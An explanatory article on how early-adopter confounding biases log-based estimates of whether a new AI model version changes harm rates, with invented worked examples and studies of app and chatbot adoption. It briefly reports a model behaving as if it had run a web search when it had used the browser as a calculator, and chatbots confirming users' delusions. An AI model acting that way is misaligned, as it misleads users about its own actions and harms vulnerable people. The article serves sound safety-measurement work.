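# Early-adopter confounding in estimates of how a new AI model version changes harm rates

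## What does it mean to say that a new model version changed the rate of harm?

Companies that run AI chatbots replace the underlying model several times a year. After each release, they want to know whether the new version made harmful events more or less common, and the obvious place to look is their conversation logs. Early-adopter confounding can bias a comparison of the two versions. The people who switch first may misuse the model more than those who switch later, or may be more easily harmed. If so, the difference in harm rates is partly due to who was using each version.

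The question is most pressing in the week after a release, when a safety team sees a count of harmful events change and has to decide whether the new version caused the change. In June 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to a small model called o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's responses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company reversed it because automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. The update may well have caused the increase, but a different set of people using o4-mini that week, or the same people asking for different things, could have produced the same rise. Pulling the update was an easy precaution that didn't require knowing the cause, but claiming that a version is safer or more dangerous than the last one does require it.

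### What deployment logs record

Deployment logs record real conversations with a released AI system, along with the time, account and model version for each. They are far too large for people to read in full, so companies usually give a sample to an automated grader, a second AI model with written instructions for recognising each kind of harmful event.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using GPT-5 Thinking to check for 20 categories of misbehaviour. It labelled only the model's final reply in each conversation. The sample left out Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its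 models. It also left out Temporary Chats, which someone planning misuse might well prefer. Any rate calculated from such a sample applies only to the kinds of use it includes.

Graders can flag harmless events and miss harmful ones. Precision is the share of flagged events that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful events that the grader catches. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors at Microsoft for eight chatbot behaviours that may hurt people psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. Their best detector reached a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76 on examples that a person had labelled. Those scores are decent, but the researchers had deliberately included many examples of the behaviours. The behaviours are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so precision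 is lower there. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to medical screening, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Because the grader makes mistakes, a new version that does no extra harm can raise the number of flagged messages more than one that doubles the harm. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags one harmless message in every 1,000. A million messages then yield 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. If a new version doubles the true amount of harm, the total rises from roughly 1,090 flags to 1,180, or 8%. If the new version instead does no extra harm but writes in a style that raises false flags from 1.0 to 1.2 per thousand, the total rises by 18%.

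The measured rate of harm also depends on the grader. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from several chatbot platforms, the share of conversations with toxic model replies ranged from 3.0% to 5.8% depending on the detection method. This is a good reason to fix the grader's instructions before a release and use the same ones afterwards, as Williams and colleagues did.

### Three kinds of harmful event

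Misuse requires both a user who asks for something harmful and a model that provides it, so its frequency depends heavily on who is asking.

A model can behave badly even when the user means no harm. One category Williams and colleagues tracked was "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Users still matter because their tasks trigger the behaviour, but their intentions matter much less.

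Harm to a vulnerable user depends on that user's state when reading the reply. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. In 0.076%, they found a severe potential for the model to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion of persecution. They mostly measured potential because transcripts usually don't show what the user went on to believe or do. Akpinar and colleagues similarly count risky model behaviour, because the harm depends on the person and may build up over many conversations.

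Published rates often mix these kinds or leave one out. Sharma and colleagues' first filter discards conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, so their figures exclude misuse by design. A release could raise one kind of harm and lower another, and a single "harm rate" would not show both changes.

### Per message, per conversation or per user

A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by a stated amount of use. The choice of divisor can determine whether the rate rises or falls. The following example uses two invented weeks with the same 1,000 people.

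| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 4,000 | |
| Messages | 50,000 | 80,000 | |
| Harmful messages | 50 | 60 | |
| Conversations with a harmful message | 40 | 40 | |
| Users with a harmful message | 20 | 20 | |
| **Harmful messages per 1,000 messages** | 1.0 | 0.75 | down 25% |
| **Share of conversations affected** | 0.8% | 1.0% | up 25% |
| **Share of active users affected** | 2.0% | 2.0% | none |

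The only change was that people held fewer, longer conversations, and the extra messages were mostly harmless. A team could truthfully report that the rate of harm fell, rose or stayed the same.

Real figures also depend on the divisor. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Conversation length matters too, because violations often start late. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations in which the first violation came after a clean opening exchange. If a new version keeps people talking longer, such violations have more chances to occur.

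A rate can also fall while total harm grows. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a case where exposure to chatbots roughly tripled and harm per unit of exposure fell to a little over half its earlier level, so total harm rose. Per-message rates suit questions about how the model behaves, and per-user rates suit those about how many people it affects. The team should choose one of these rates before looking at the results.

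### The comparison nobody can see

The version effect is the difference in harm rate that the new version causes for the same users over the same period. For one user in one week, it is *N* − *O*, where *N* is the user's harm rate on the new version and *O* is the rate the same user would have had that week on the old one. The logs never contain both numbers, because even someone who uses both versions in a week gets an answer to each message from only one of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one attempt to estimate the missing number, which is to replay old conversations on the new model.

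The average effect of a new version depends on which users are included. Suppose 100 of 1,000 equally active users have switched. The new version prevents four harmful events per 10,000 messages for them, but would prevent only one for the other 900. The average reduction is therefore 4 per 10,000 messages among those who have switched and 1.3 across all users. A team deciding whether to withdraw a version that only the first 100 people use needs the average for those 100. If a company is about to move everybody to the new version, it needs the average across all users, which early data alone cannot provide, even with a clean comparison.

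Under this definition, the version effect includes any harm that results when the new model leads the same people to talk longer or confide more. It excludes changes in harm that occur because the release brings in different people and so changes the user mix, meaning the shares of use that come from different kinds of user.

Confounding occurs when something affects both which version a person uses and how much harm occurs, so that version and harm are correlated even if the version has no effect on harm. For example, people who like testing limits might both try each new model immediately and ask it for forbidden material. Early adopters are the users who move to a version soon after it becomes available. Early-adopter confounding is the error in the estimated version effect that arises because these users would have had a different harm rate from other users on any version.

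In addition to their December sample, Sharma and colleagues graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, close to the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards riskier topics could not fully explain the rise, because rates also went up within those topics. Signs of vulnerability in users increased too, perhaps because people had become more willing to disclose their troubles, or because more vulnerable people had started leaving ratings. The increase also built up over several months, whereas a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump. The researchers did not attribute the rise to any version, though I think most readers of the raw chart would have.

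### How a version reaches its users

Whether early users are unusual depends largely on who decides when they switch. With a model menu, the user decides. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, paying users found it under "more models", so anyone using it that month had sought it out. Such choices can last. When new models arrived in September 2026, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool Codex kept any model the user had selected manually, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

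Developers who build on a model through its programming interface have even more control. From Anthropic's 4.6 generation onwards, each model name refers to one fixed snapshot, so a developer switches models only by changing the name. Microsoft's *Model versions* describes options to upgrade when the default changes, upgrade when the old version expires, or not upgrade automatically. Developers can't use an old model indefinitely, though, because requests to a retired model fail, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains. People who use a developer's app usually have no say in when it changes models. Similarly, OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra off by default for eligible business and university workspaces, and the workspace owner decides when to turn it on.

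When a company stages access by price, it sets the release dates, but users have already chosen their plans. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in ChatGPT's chat tab to paying plans on 7 October 2026 and to the Free and Go plans a day later. The higher tiers received GPT-6 Sol and the lower ones GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes a similar split. 9to5Mac reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users over the following days.

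When a company rolls out a new model gradually within a plan, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 in August 2025, users don't choose when they get it. Early and late accounts are then comparable if the company orders them at random, but not if it orders them by country or device.

When a new version automatically replaces the default, the unusual group is the users who stay on the old version, not those who move to the new one. NDTV's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT a smarter, sharper default model free for everyone* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant became the standard model for all ChatGPT users, but paying subscribers could keep its predecessor for another three months. Users therefore didn't have to be keen on the new version to end up on it, whereas staying on the old one required a subscription and a choice to keep it.

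Sometimes the model a user gets depends on the content of the conversation. From October 2025, OpenAI sent sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to an updated GPT-5 Instant when users had selected the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. This routing alone would make distressed users overrepresented in GPT-5 Instant's logs from that period.

### Three naive comparisons

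A team with logs and no experiment has three easy calculations to hand.

- **Before and after the release.** The team compares all traffic in the weeks before with all traffic in the weeks after. Everything else that changed in the meantime gets mixed in, and during a slow rollout much of the "after" traffic still comes from the old version. Williams and colleagues found that for the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, though for the categories with the largest swings it was the other way round. Part of that variation may come from changes to the instructions OpenAI gives the model, which can alter behaviour while the version name in the log stays the same.
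- **New version against old in the same week.** This removes the calendar but leaves the difference between the people on each version, which can be large enough to make a safer model look more harmful. It is the comparison most exposed to early-adopter confounding.
- **The same users before and after they switch.** Lasting differences between people drop out, because each person is compared with themselves. Changes within a person remain. Someone may try a new model just as they start a risky project or enter a bad month, and the rise in harm would then have come on the old version too.

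## How can a safer version look more harmful?

A new version can reduce harm for everyone who uses it and still show a higher harm rate in the logs than the version it replaced. This happens when the people who switch first already had a much higher harm rate than everyone else.

### The error formula

Consider the comparison between the new and old versions in the same week. The team can measure *N*(switchers), the harm rate on the new version of the people who have switched, and *O*(stayers), the harm rate of the people still on the old one. The missing number is *O*(switchers), the switchers' own rate on the old version. Adding it and subtracting it again leaves the difference unchanged but splits it into two parts:

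*N*(switchers) − *O*(stayers) = [*N*(switchers) − *O*(switchers)] + [*O*(switchers) − *O*(stayers)]

**Observed difference = version effect on switchers + early-adopter confounding**

The confounding term is the gap the two groups would have shown if everyone had stayed on the old version. Economists call it selection bias, and *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) traces this way of dividing up the observed difference to Angrist and Pischke's 2009 textbook. The logs give only the total difference, so a rise of 10 could come from a harmful version with ordinary users or a safe version with risky ones. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that selection bias can be arbitrarily large when treatment isn't randomised. A harm rate can't exceed 100% of messages, but that limit is too high to be useful when the true rate is a few dozen per 100,000.

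A team that wants the average effect across all users has to account for another term, because that average can differ from the effect on switchers. Causal Inference: The Mixtape's *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* shows this with ten invented cancer patients and a doctor who knows which treatment will give each of them the longest life. Surgery would add an average of 0.6 years compared with chemotherapy if all ten had it. Yet the five patients who get surgery live an average of 0.4 years less than the five who get chemotherapy. The surgery patients would have lived 4.8 years less than the others if all ten had received chemotherapy. The doctor operates only on people who benefit from surgery, which shifts the comparison 3.8 years in surgery's favor but doesn't fully offset the 4.8. The observed difference is therefore 0.6 − 4.8 + 3.8 = −0.4 years.

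### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 100,000 users, and a small group use it heavily and have more harmful interactions with it.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages per user per week | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Messages per week | 500,000 | 900,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Harmful events per week, old version | 300 | 90 | 390 |
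| **Harmful events per 100,000 messages** | 60 | 10 | 27.9 |
| Share who switch in week one | 60% | 10% | 15% |

Suppose first that the new version makes no difference to harm. In week one, the switchers from group A send 300,000 messages with 180 harmful events, and those from group B send 90,000 messages with 9. The new version's rate is 189 events in 390,000 messages, or 48.5 per 100,000. Those still on the old version have 201 events in 1,010,000 messages, or 19.9 per 100,000. The new version looks more than twice as harmful as the old one and 74% more harmful than the service was before the release, even though the two models are equally safe.

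Suppose the new version cuts everyone's harm rate by 30%. The switchers' 189 events fall to about 132, and the new version's rate is 33.9 per 100,000. That is still 22% higher than the 27.9 before the release and 70% higher than the old version's rate in the same week. In the formula, the version effect on switchers is −14.5 and the confounding is +28.6, which leaves an apparent increase of 14.0 after rounding. The new version would have to cut harm by 43% to look as safe as the service did before the release, and by 59% to look as safe as the old version in the same week.

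With two groups, the confounding error equals the gap in their harm rates multiplied by the difference in one group's share of traffic between the two versions. Group A sends 77% of the messages on the new version and 20% of those on the old one, a difference of about 57 percentage points. Multiplying that by the 50-point gap in harm rates gives an error of 28.6 points. The error would be zero if the two groups were equally prone to harm on the old version, or if each group made up the same share of traffic on both versions.

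LinkedIn had the same mismatch when it replaced its main mobile app in November 2015 and wanted to know whether members preferred the new one. According to *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), the company could survey all active users about the old app but only adopters about the new one. Members who hadn't upgraded differed from adopters in how much they used the app and how they answered the survey, so the researchers had to make the two populations comparable before comparing their scores.

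### Why the rates drift as adoption spreads

The size of the error changes over time. The next table continues the example with an invented adoption pattern and the same true 30% cut. Rates are again per 100,000 messages.

| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A on new version | 0% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Group B on new version | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
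| **New version's harm rate** | – | 33.9 | 27.9 | 22.9 | 19.5 |
| **Old version's harm rate** | 27.9 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 16.1 | – |
| **All traffic** | 27.9 | 23.8 | 22.1 | 20.9 | 19.5 |

A team comparing the new version with the service before the release would report that it was 22% worse in week one, no different in week two, and 30% better in week four. Only the week-four estimate is right. The new version's harm rate falls by 43% over the month even though the model doesn't change. If the company had shipped a safety patch in week two, the team would probably have credited the patch with the decline.

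The old version's rate falls too, because the riskier users are leaving it. Between weeks one and three, both versions therefore appear to become safer. For example, the people who switch in week two have an average rate of 27.9 on the old version, higher than the group they leave, and 19.5 on the new version, lower than the group they join, so their move lowers both averages. Doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. When better scans move the mildest undiagnosed cases from the "healthy" group to the "sick" group, average survival improves in both, even if nobody lives any longer.

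How long the drift lasts depends on how the product reaches people. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes online services such as Bing from installed software such as the Edge browser. A change to a service can reach every user as soon as the company deploys it, but people have to upgrade installed software, so the population on the new version keeps changing. A chatbot with a model menu runs on the company's servers, but it resembles Edge because users choose when to switch versions.

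Software companies have seen this drift in their own data. In *Causal Inference in Repeated Observational Studies* (2015), von Brzeski, Taddy and Draper found that the average activity of users on each new version of an eBay product declined as later adopters joined. Mozilla saw something similar with crashes in its Firefox browser. When Firefox 56.0.2 came out, its crash rate was far higher than those of the two previous releases, but both of those had also looked terrible at first, according to *Better or worse* (2017), a post by a developer of Mozilla's crash dashboard.

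The developer gives two likely reasons. First, Firefox installs an update when the browser restarts, and a crash makes people restart it, so users whose browsers crash a lot tend to get the new version sooner. This is a direct form of early-adopter confounding, because harm on the old version moves people to the new one. Similarly, a chatbot user might try a new model because the old one refused a request. Second, Mozilla divides crashes by hours of use, and users have had little time to accumulate hours on a release that is a few minutes old.

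*Mission Control update* (2018) explains that Mozilla compared releases at the same age. If Firefox 59 has been out for two weeks, the dashboard compares it with the first two weeks of Firefox 58. This would work perfectly in the invented example if the previous version had spread through the same groups at the same speed. That version's first-week rate would have been 48.5, and the new version's rate of 33.9 is 30% lower. The method fails to the extent that different people adopt different releases early, and Mozilla's developer described the adjusted comparison as "still not apples-to-apples".

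### Reweighting to a fixed user mix

If the team can tell the two groups apart, it can remove the error in week one by comparing the versions within each group. Group A has 60 harmful events per 100,000 messages on the old version and 42 on the new one. Group B has 10 and 7. Each group's rate is 30% lower on the new version.

To get a single rate for each version across the whole service, the team averages the group rates, using the same weights for both versions. The weights are each group's share of messages before the release, which was 36% for group A and 64% for group B. This gives a rate of 27.9 for the old version and 19.5 for the new one, which is the correct 30% reduction. The raw figures reach 19.5 only in week four, when everybody has switched. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to compare death rates between a country with a young population and one with an old population.

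In Simpson's paradox, a comparison reverses when the analyst splits the data into groups. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) gives a classic medical example that compares open surgery for kidney stones with a less invasive procedure. Surgery succeeded more often for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), but less often across all patients (78% against 83%). About three-quarters of the surgery patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with under a quarter of the others. Similarly, the new chatbot version started out with the difficult users.

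The choice of mix matters when the version affects the groups differently. Suppose the new version cuts harm by 30% in group A and doesn't change it in group B. The overall reduction is 23% with the whole service's mix and 29% with the mix of people who switched in week one.

Reweighting can also make the result depend on very few events. In week one, the expected number of harmful events among switchers from group B is only about six, yet their rate gets 64% of the weight. Chance could easily produce three or ten events instead. If all the other counts were exactly as expected, the estimated reduction would be 38% with three events and 21% with ten.

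The example also makes two optimistic assumptions, that the team knows who belongs to which group and that the 60% of group A who switched are just like the 40% who didn't. If the most reckless members of group A switch first, the comparison within group A is also biased, and reweighting the groups can't remove that bias.

### When the error flatters the new version

Early adopters may also be safer than average. If the harm rates in the example are swapped and everything else stays the same, the heavy users in group A have 10 harmful events per 100,000 messages and group B has 60. The rate before the release is then 42.1. Group A still switches first, so a new version that makes no difference to harm has a rate of 21.5 in week one and appears to halve the harm rate. Even a version that increases everyone's harm by 30% has a rate of 28.0, so it appears to reduce harm by a third. This is the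 more dangerous mistake, because a team that sees harm apparently falling has little reason to investigate. The new version's rate would then rise as group B switched, and the team might blame a later event.

The swapped version of the example is plausible. Sharma and colleagues analysed Claude conversations and found moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health and of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. If programmers are the first to try a new model, its early traffic will be full of conversations that rarely carry this risk.

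Suppose a service has only two kinds of conversation, with harm rates of 8% for those about relationships and 1% for those about software. If relationships make up 10% of its usual traffic but 2% of the traffic on a new version, the overall harm rate would fall by about a third, from 1.7% to 1.1%, without any change in how the model behaves.

The direction of the error can therefore differ between kinds of harm in the same release. Early users might include unusually many people probing for forbidden material and unusually many programmers who don't ask chatbots for personal advice. The new version would then look worse than it is on misuse and better than it is on harm to vulnerable users. Only evidence about real early adopters can show whether they fit this pattern.

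### Why heavy users count for more

Group A in the original example makes up 10% of users but sends 36% of the messages and accounts for 77% of the harmful events. A rate per message gives a person who sends 50 messages five times the weight of one who sends 10, so the rate can change substantially when a few thousand heavy users switch versions. *Mission Control 1.0* (2018) describes the same problem at Mozilla, where the high volume of use on Windows dominated Firefox's overall crash rate, so the dashboard began breaking the results down by platform.

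An alternative is to calculate each user's rate and then average those rates. *A dirty dozen* (2017), which lists common mistakes in interpreting online experiments, favors this kind of average because it is more sensitive and less affected by outliers. It also recommends reporting the numerator and denominator alongside any ratio, so that readers can see which of them changed.

Averaging across users doesn't remove early-adopter confounding, however, and in this example it makes the comparison with the period before the release more misleading. The average user's rate before the release is 15 per 100,000 messages. In week one, 6,000 of the 15,000 people on the new version come from group A, and the average rate across all 15,000 is 21, even after the true 30% cut. The new version therefore looks 40% worse than the service did before the release, compared with 22% worse when averaging across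 messages. The gap is larger because group A's share of users quadruples, from 10% to 40%, while its share of messages only about doubles.

Heavy users can also contribute significantly to bias in short experiments, as *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed mathematically. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will appear in the first three days after a release, while someone who uses it once a month probably won't. An average over those three days' users therefore mostly reflects frequent users, even if the company moved every account to the new version at the same moment.

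### What comparing all traffic does and doesn't fix

Comparing all traffic before and after the release avoids bias from who switched first if the same people use the service in both periods, because everyone is counted in both. In week one of the example, the overall rate falls from 27.9 to 23.8. This correctly shows an improvement, but the fall is only 15% because the people who had switched would have accounted for less than half of the harm without the new version. The comparison shows the full 30% reduction once everyone has switched.

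This dilution is severe when a rollout starts small. In *Catching Anomalies Early in Mobile App Releases*, Leung describes the problem at Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network that may give a new app version to 1% of users on the first day. A bug that loses 5% of those users' sessions would reduce the company's total sessions by only about 0.05%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Early adopters are also more active than other users, so the drop might actually be 0.06% or 0.07%, and the team doesn't know the size in advance.

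The people using the service can also differ between the two periods. Suppose publicity around the release attracts 10,000 new users in week one who behave like group A and go straight to the new version. The rate across all traffic would then be 28.6, slightly higher than before the release, even though the new version is 30% safer for everybody who uses it.

New arrivals can also reverse a trend over longer periods. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) found that the average Reddit comment became shorter over the years, even though each year's new users wrote longer comments as time went on, after an initial drop. The average fell because later groups started with shorter comments and made up a growing share of the site. ChatGPT's user population has also changed a great deal. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, 2025) reports that early users were disproportionately male but that the gap has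 narrowed dramatically, that use has grown faster in lower-income countries, and that messages unrelated to work have grown faster than work messages. A comparison across several months of 2025 would include some of that change.

Even with no newcomers, existing users may change how much they write. If curiosity led group A to send 75 messages each in release week instead of 50, the rate across all traffic would rise from 27.9 to 32.7, with no change in either model or in anyone's own harm rate. *Treatment effects at the margin* (2025), an economics paper about employers before and after a reform, separates these two problems in its formula for the before-and-after difference, which has one term for the effect of the reform, one for different firms entering the market, and one for changes in the weight of each firm.

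Events outside the service also affect the comparison. The first three days after a Tuesday release contain no weekend, and people may well bring different problems to a chatbot on a Sunday night than on a Wednesday morning. Comparing whole weeks corrects for this, and comparing with the same weeks of the previous year may help with school holidays and exams. A news story that sends worried people to the chatbot in release week is harder to correct for, because there may be no similar week for comparison.

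## Who switches to a new version first?

The invented example assumed that heavy users switch first. Evidence from phone apps supports this, as heavy users of an app tend to move to its new versions sooner. The evidence on AI models is more limited, and much of it concerns related questions, such as how long people have used a chatbot or which model they pick from a menu.

### What marketing theory assumes

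The best-known account of how new products spread is *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the sociologist Everett Rogers. Rogers sorted people by when they adopt an innovation. An open marketing textbook hosted by CAUL, the council of Australian university librarians, gives the shares as 2.5% innovators, 13.5% early adopters, 34% early majority, 34% late majority and 16% laggards. These shares follow from Rogers's definitions, because he assumed that adoption times follow a bell curve and cut it at fixed distances from the average. A company therefore can't use them to estimate how many of its users will switch in the first week. His "early adopters" are also a narrower group than the early adopters of a model version, because he counts innovators separately.

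In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass turned the idea into a formula. The chance that someone who hasn't yet adopted a product does so in the next period is:

*p* + *q* × (share of people who have already adopted)

Here *p* stands for influences such as advertising, and *q* for the influence of people who already have the product. If *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.4, 30 out of 1,000 people adopt in the first week and about 41 in the second, and weekly adoptions keep growing until nearly half have adopted. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is zero, 500 people adopt in the first week, 250 in the second and 125 in the third.

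Both theories describe a single innovation that people start without and adopt once. But someone who switches to a new model version already has the old one, may go back to it, and may have no choice if the company moves everyone. The next version can also arrive before the slowest users have switched to this one. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) describes an AI document tool that one large company gave to 1,200 workers, which began as a chat window and ended up automating whole tasks. The typical error of Bass's model was more than four times that of a two-component model, though this comparison is based on only 40 observations from one company.

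Early adopters may also be more forgiving. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of people's votes on AI answers, cites earlier research finding that early adopters tend to like a product more than later buyers do. If that holds for chatbots, a company that measures harm through complaints may underestimate it in the first weeks after a release.

### Evidence from phone apps

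Phone apps are a closer match for AI models, because developers update them often and most users already have an older version. *Adoption of Recurrent Innovations* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examines how people adopt these updates. Its preprint, *Understanding Diffusion of Recurrent Innovations* (Lin, 2021), describes records from a Chinese analytics company covering 17 million Android users, 217,285 apps and 17 billion sessions between August 2018 and June 2019. Each record showed which version of an app someone opened and for how long, but not what they did in it.

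The number of new users starting on each version of a popular video app roughly followed the bell curve that Rogers described. But most existing users who updated did so within days, so their curve rose steeply and then trailed off, much like the second Bass example.

*Exploring Mobile App Updates* (University of Arizona College of Information Science, 2024) adds three types of user to Rogers's five. Immediate adopters update almost at once, often within a day. Preservers keep an old version when a newer one is available. Retro-adopters update and then go back. In the preprint, preservers made up more than 20% of adopters for about 90% of versions. Immediate adopters did so for 57% of versions, and retro-adopters for 0.5%.

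Lin also tried to predict who would update. Lin took people who had used an app in the 30 days before a release and checked whether they opened the new version in the next 30. They did in about a fifth of roughly a million cases. The best predictor of whether someone updated was how often they had adopted the previous eight versions. The best predictor of how soon they updated was the number of days they had used the app in the past two weeks, with frequent users updating sooner. The best model explained only 27% of the variation in timing, so many heavy users must have been slow to update.

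Part of this pattern may arise because the study dates an update from the first time the person opens the new version. If two phones install an update automatically on the same night, a daily user counts as adopting it the next day, while a weekly user may not count until several days later. Early adoption may therefore not reflect enthusiasm, but this makes little difference when comparing harm rates, because heavy users are overrepresented in the early deployment logs whether or not they were keen to switch.

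Automatic updates affect what early adoption suggests about a user's character. Someone who switches immediately may just have left a setting on, which is little evidence that they like testing limits. However, a survey of Android users that Lin cites found that people who avoid automatic updates tend to take fewer risks and be more careful about security, so people who get updates automatically may be somewhat less cautious than average.

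*A/B Testing using Google's Staged Rollouts* (Weber, 2017) describes how Twitch, the live-streaming company, offered a new version of its Android app to a random 10% of users through Google's app store. Twitch compared the people who updated within a week, 8.3% of active users, with people who hadn't updated. The updaters had already been using Twitch more often before the test began.

Google chose at random who was offered the update, but Twitch grouped people by whether they had installed it. About a sixth of those offered the update took more than a week to install it. If these slower people used the app half as much as the others, leaving them out would raise the test group's average activity by about 9%, so even a small amount of self-selection can bias the results of a random rollout.

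Weber found that country and phone model didn't explain the gap, but the groups differed in when people had started using Twitch and how many updates they had installed before. A team that checked only country and device would have wrongly concluded that the groups were alike. eBay saw activity on each version decline as later adopters joined, which is also consistent with early and later adopters being different.

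Twelve months after LinkedIn launched its new mobile app, about 5% of users were still on the old one, according to *Scalable Online Survey Framework*. Their engagement and survey answers differed from those of adopters. When the researchers corrected the survey scores, members' activity level and whether they were looking for a job made the most difference in almost every country, although job seekers were also much more likely to answer the survey in the first place.

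### Early to AI, early to a version, or choosing a stronger model

Early adopters of a version switch to a new model soon after its release. Studies of AI users often measure a related behavior instead, such as signing up for a chatbot before most people did or choosing a stronger model from a menu, whether or not it is the newest.

Long-time users don't have to be the first to use a new version. Someone who signed up in 2023 may never open the model menu, while someone who signs up in release week may start on the newest version without knowing an older one exists. Weber similarly found that Twitch's new app spread faster when the count included people who had just joined. Early traffic on a new version can therefore contain unusually many long-time users, unusually many beginners, or both.

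### How long-standing Claude users differ

Anthropic (2026) studied early adopters of AI in the *Learning curves* edition of its Economic Index. It sampled a million conversations from the Claude.ai website and Anthropic's developer interface between 5 and 12 February 2026, then compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users.

Longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely than newer users to use Claude for work. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations among people who had signed up a year earlier and 44% among the newest users. The types of request whose users had been signed up longest included AI research and startup fundraising, while those with the newest users included writing haikus and checking sports scores.

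Long-standing users also succeeded more often, as judged by Claude. Their success rate was 10% higher according to Anthropic's summary, and about 5 percentage points higher in its regressions. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points when it also accounted for the model, type of use and country.

Anthropic offers three explanations for why long-standing users succeed more. People may learn to use Claude better with practice. Early users may have been different from the start; for example, more of them may have been programmers. Or people who got little out of Claude may have left, leaving only satisfied users in the older groups. The controls make it unlikely that long-standing users succeed only because they bring easier tasks. But with data from a single week, the controls can't show whether someone who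 does the same task well has learned from using Claude or was always good at it.

The explanation affects which remedy would work. Comparing the same people before and after they switch removes lasting differences between people, but not the effects of learning.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* reports OpenAI figures showing that people send 50% more messages a day after six months of use. They may have found more uses for ChatGPT, or the light users may have stopped using it.

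The user mix can also change quickly while new models are coming out. Anthropic sampled conversations in November 2025, just before it released Claude Opus 4.5, and again in February, the week it released Opus 4.6. Between the two samples, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes some of this change to student holidays and to casual users who signed up around February. The earlier *Economic primitives* edition (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar pattern across countries, where early users tend to have technical or educational purposes and personal use grows as adoption spreads. None of these findings measure who moved to Opus 4.5 or 4.6 first.

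### Who chooses a stronger model

Opus is the most capable of Claude's three classes, and Sonnet was the default in Anthropic's February sample. Opus accounted for 51% of use by paying Claude.ai users, including 55% for computing tasks and 45% for educational ones. Anthropic suggests that technical users may notice the better performance, while students may be more careful about usage limits or have tasks that Sonnet already handles well.

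People also use Opus more for higher-paid types of work. For every extra $10 in the US hourly wage for a type of task, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points among developers. A new Opus model would therefore probably attract a different mix of tasks from a new Sonnet model, even if nobody chose a model for being new.

Most people don't choose which model they use. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes figures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave in August 2025, just after GPT-5 launched. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning by itself, whereas people previously had to select a reasoning model from the menu. Earlier logs of reasoning models therefore came from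 the small group of people who had chosen to use them.

### How fast new AI versions spread

Some of the most detailed data on who switches first comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where people and apps can send requests to hundreds of models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked its daily traffic from January to April 2025. Use of three new models jumped at release. Two levelled off within a few weeks, while use of the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept growing, but more slowly.

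The new models didn't all draw their traffic from the same source. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, which suggests existing users were upgrading. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without an obvious fall in the use of comparable models. If its users were mostly newcomers, a safety team would have no earlier record of their behaviour. But Fradkin had only totals of text processed, not individual users' histories, and OpenRouter's traffic leans heavily towards programming and role-play.

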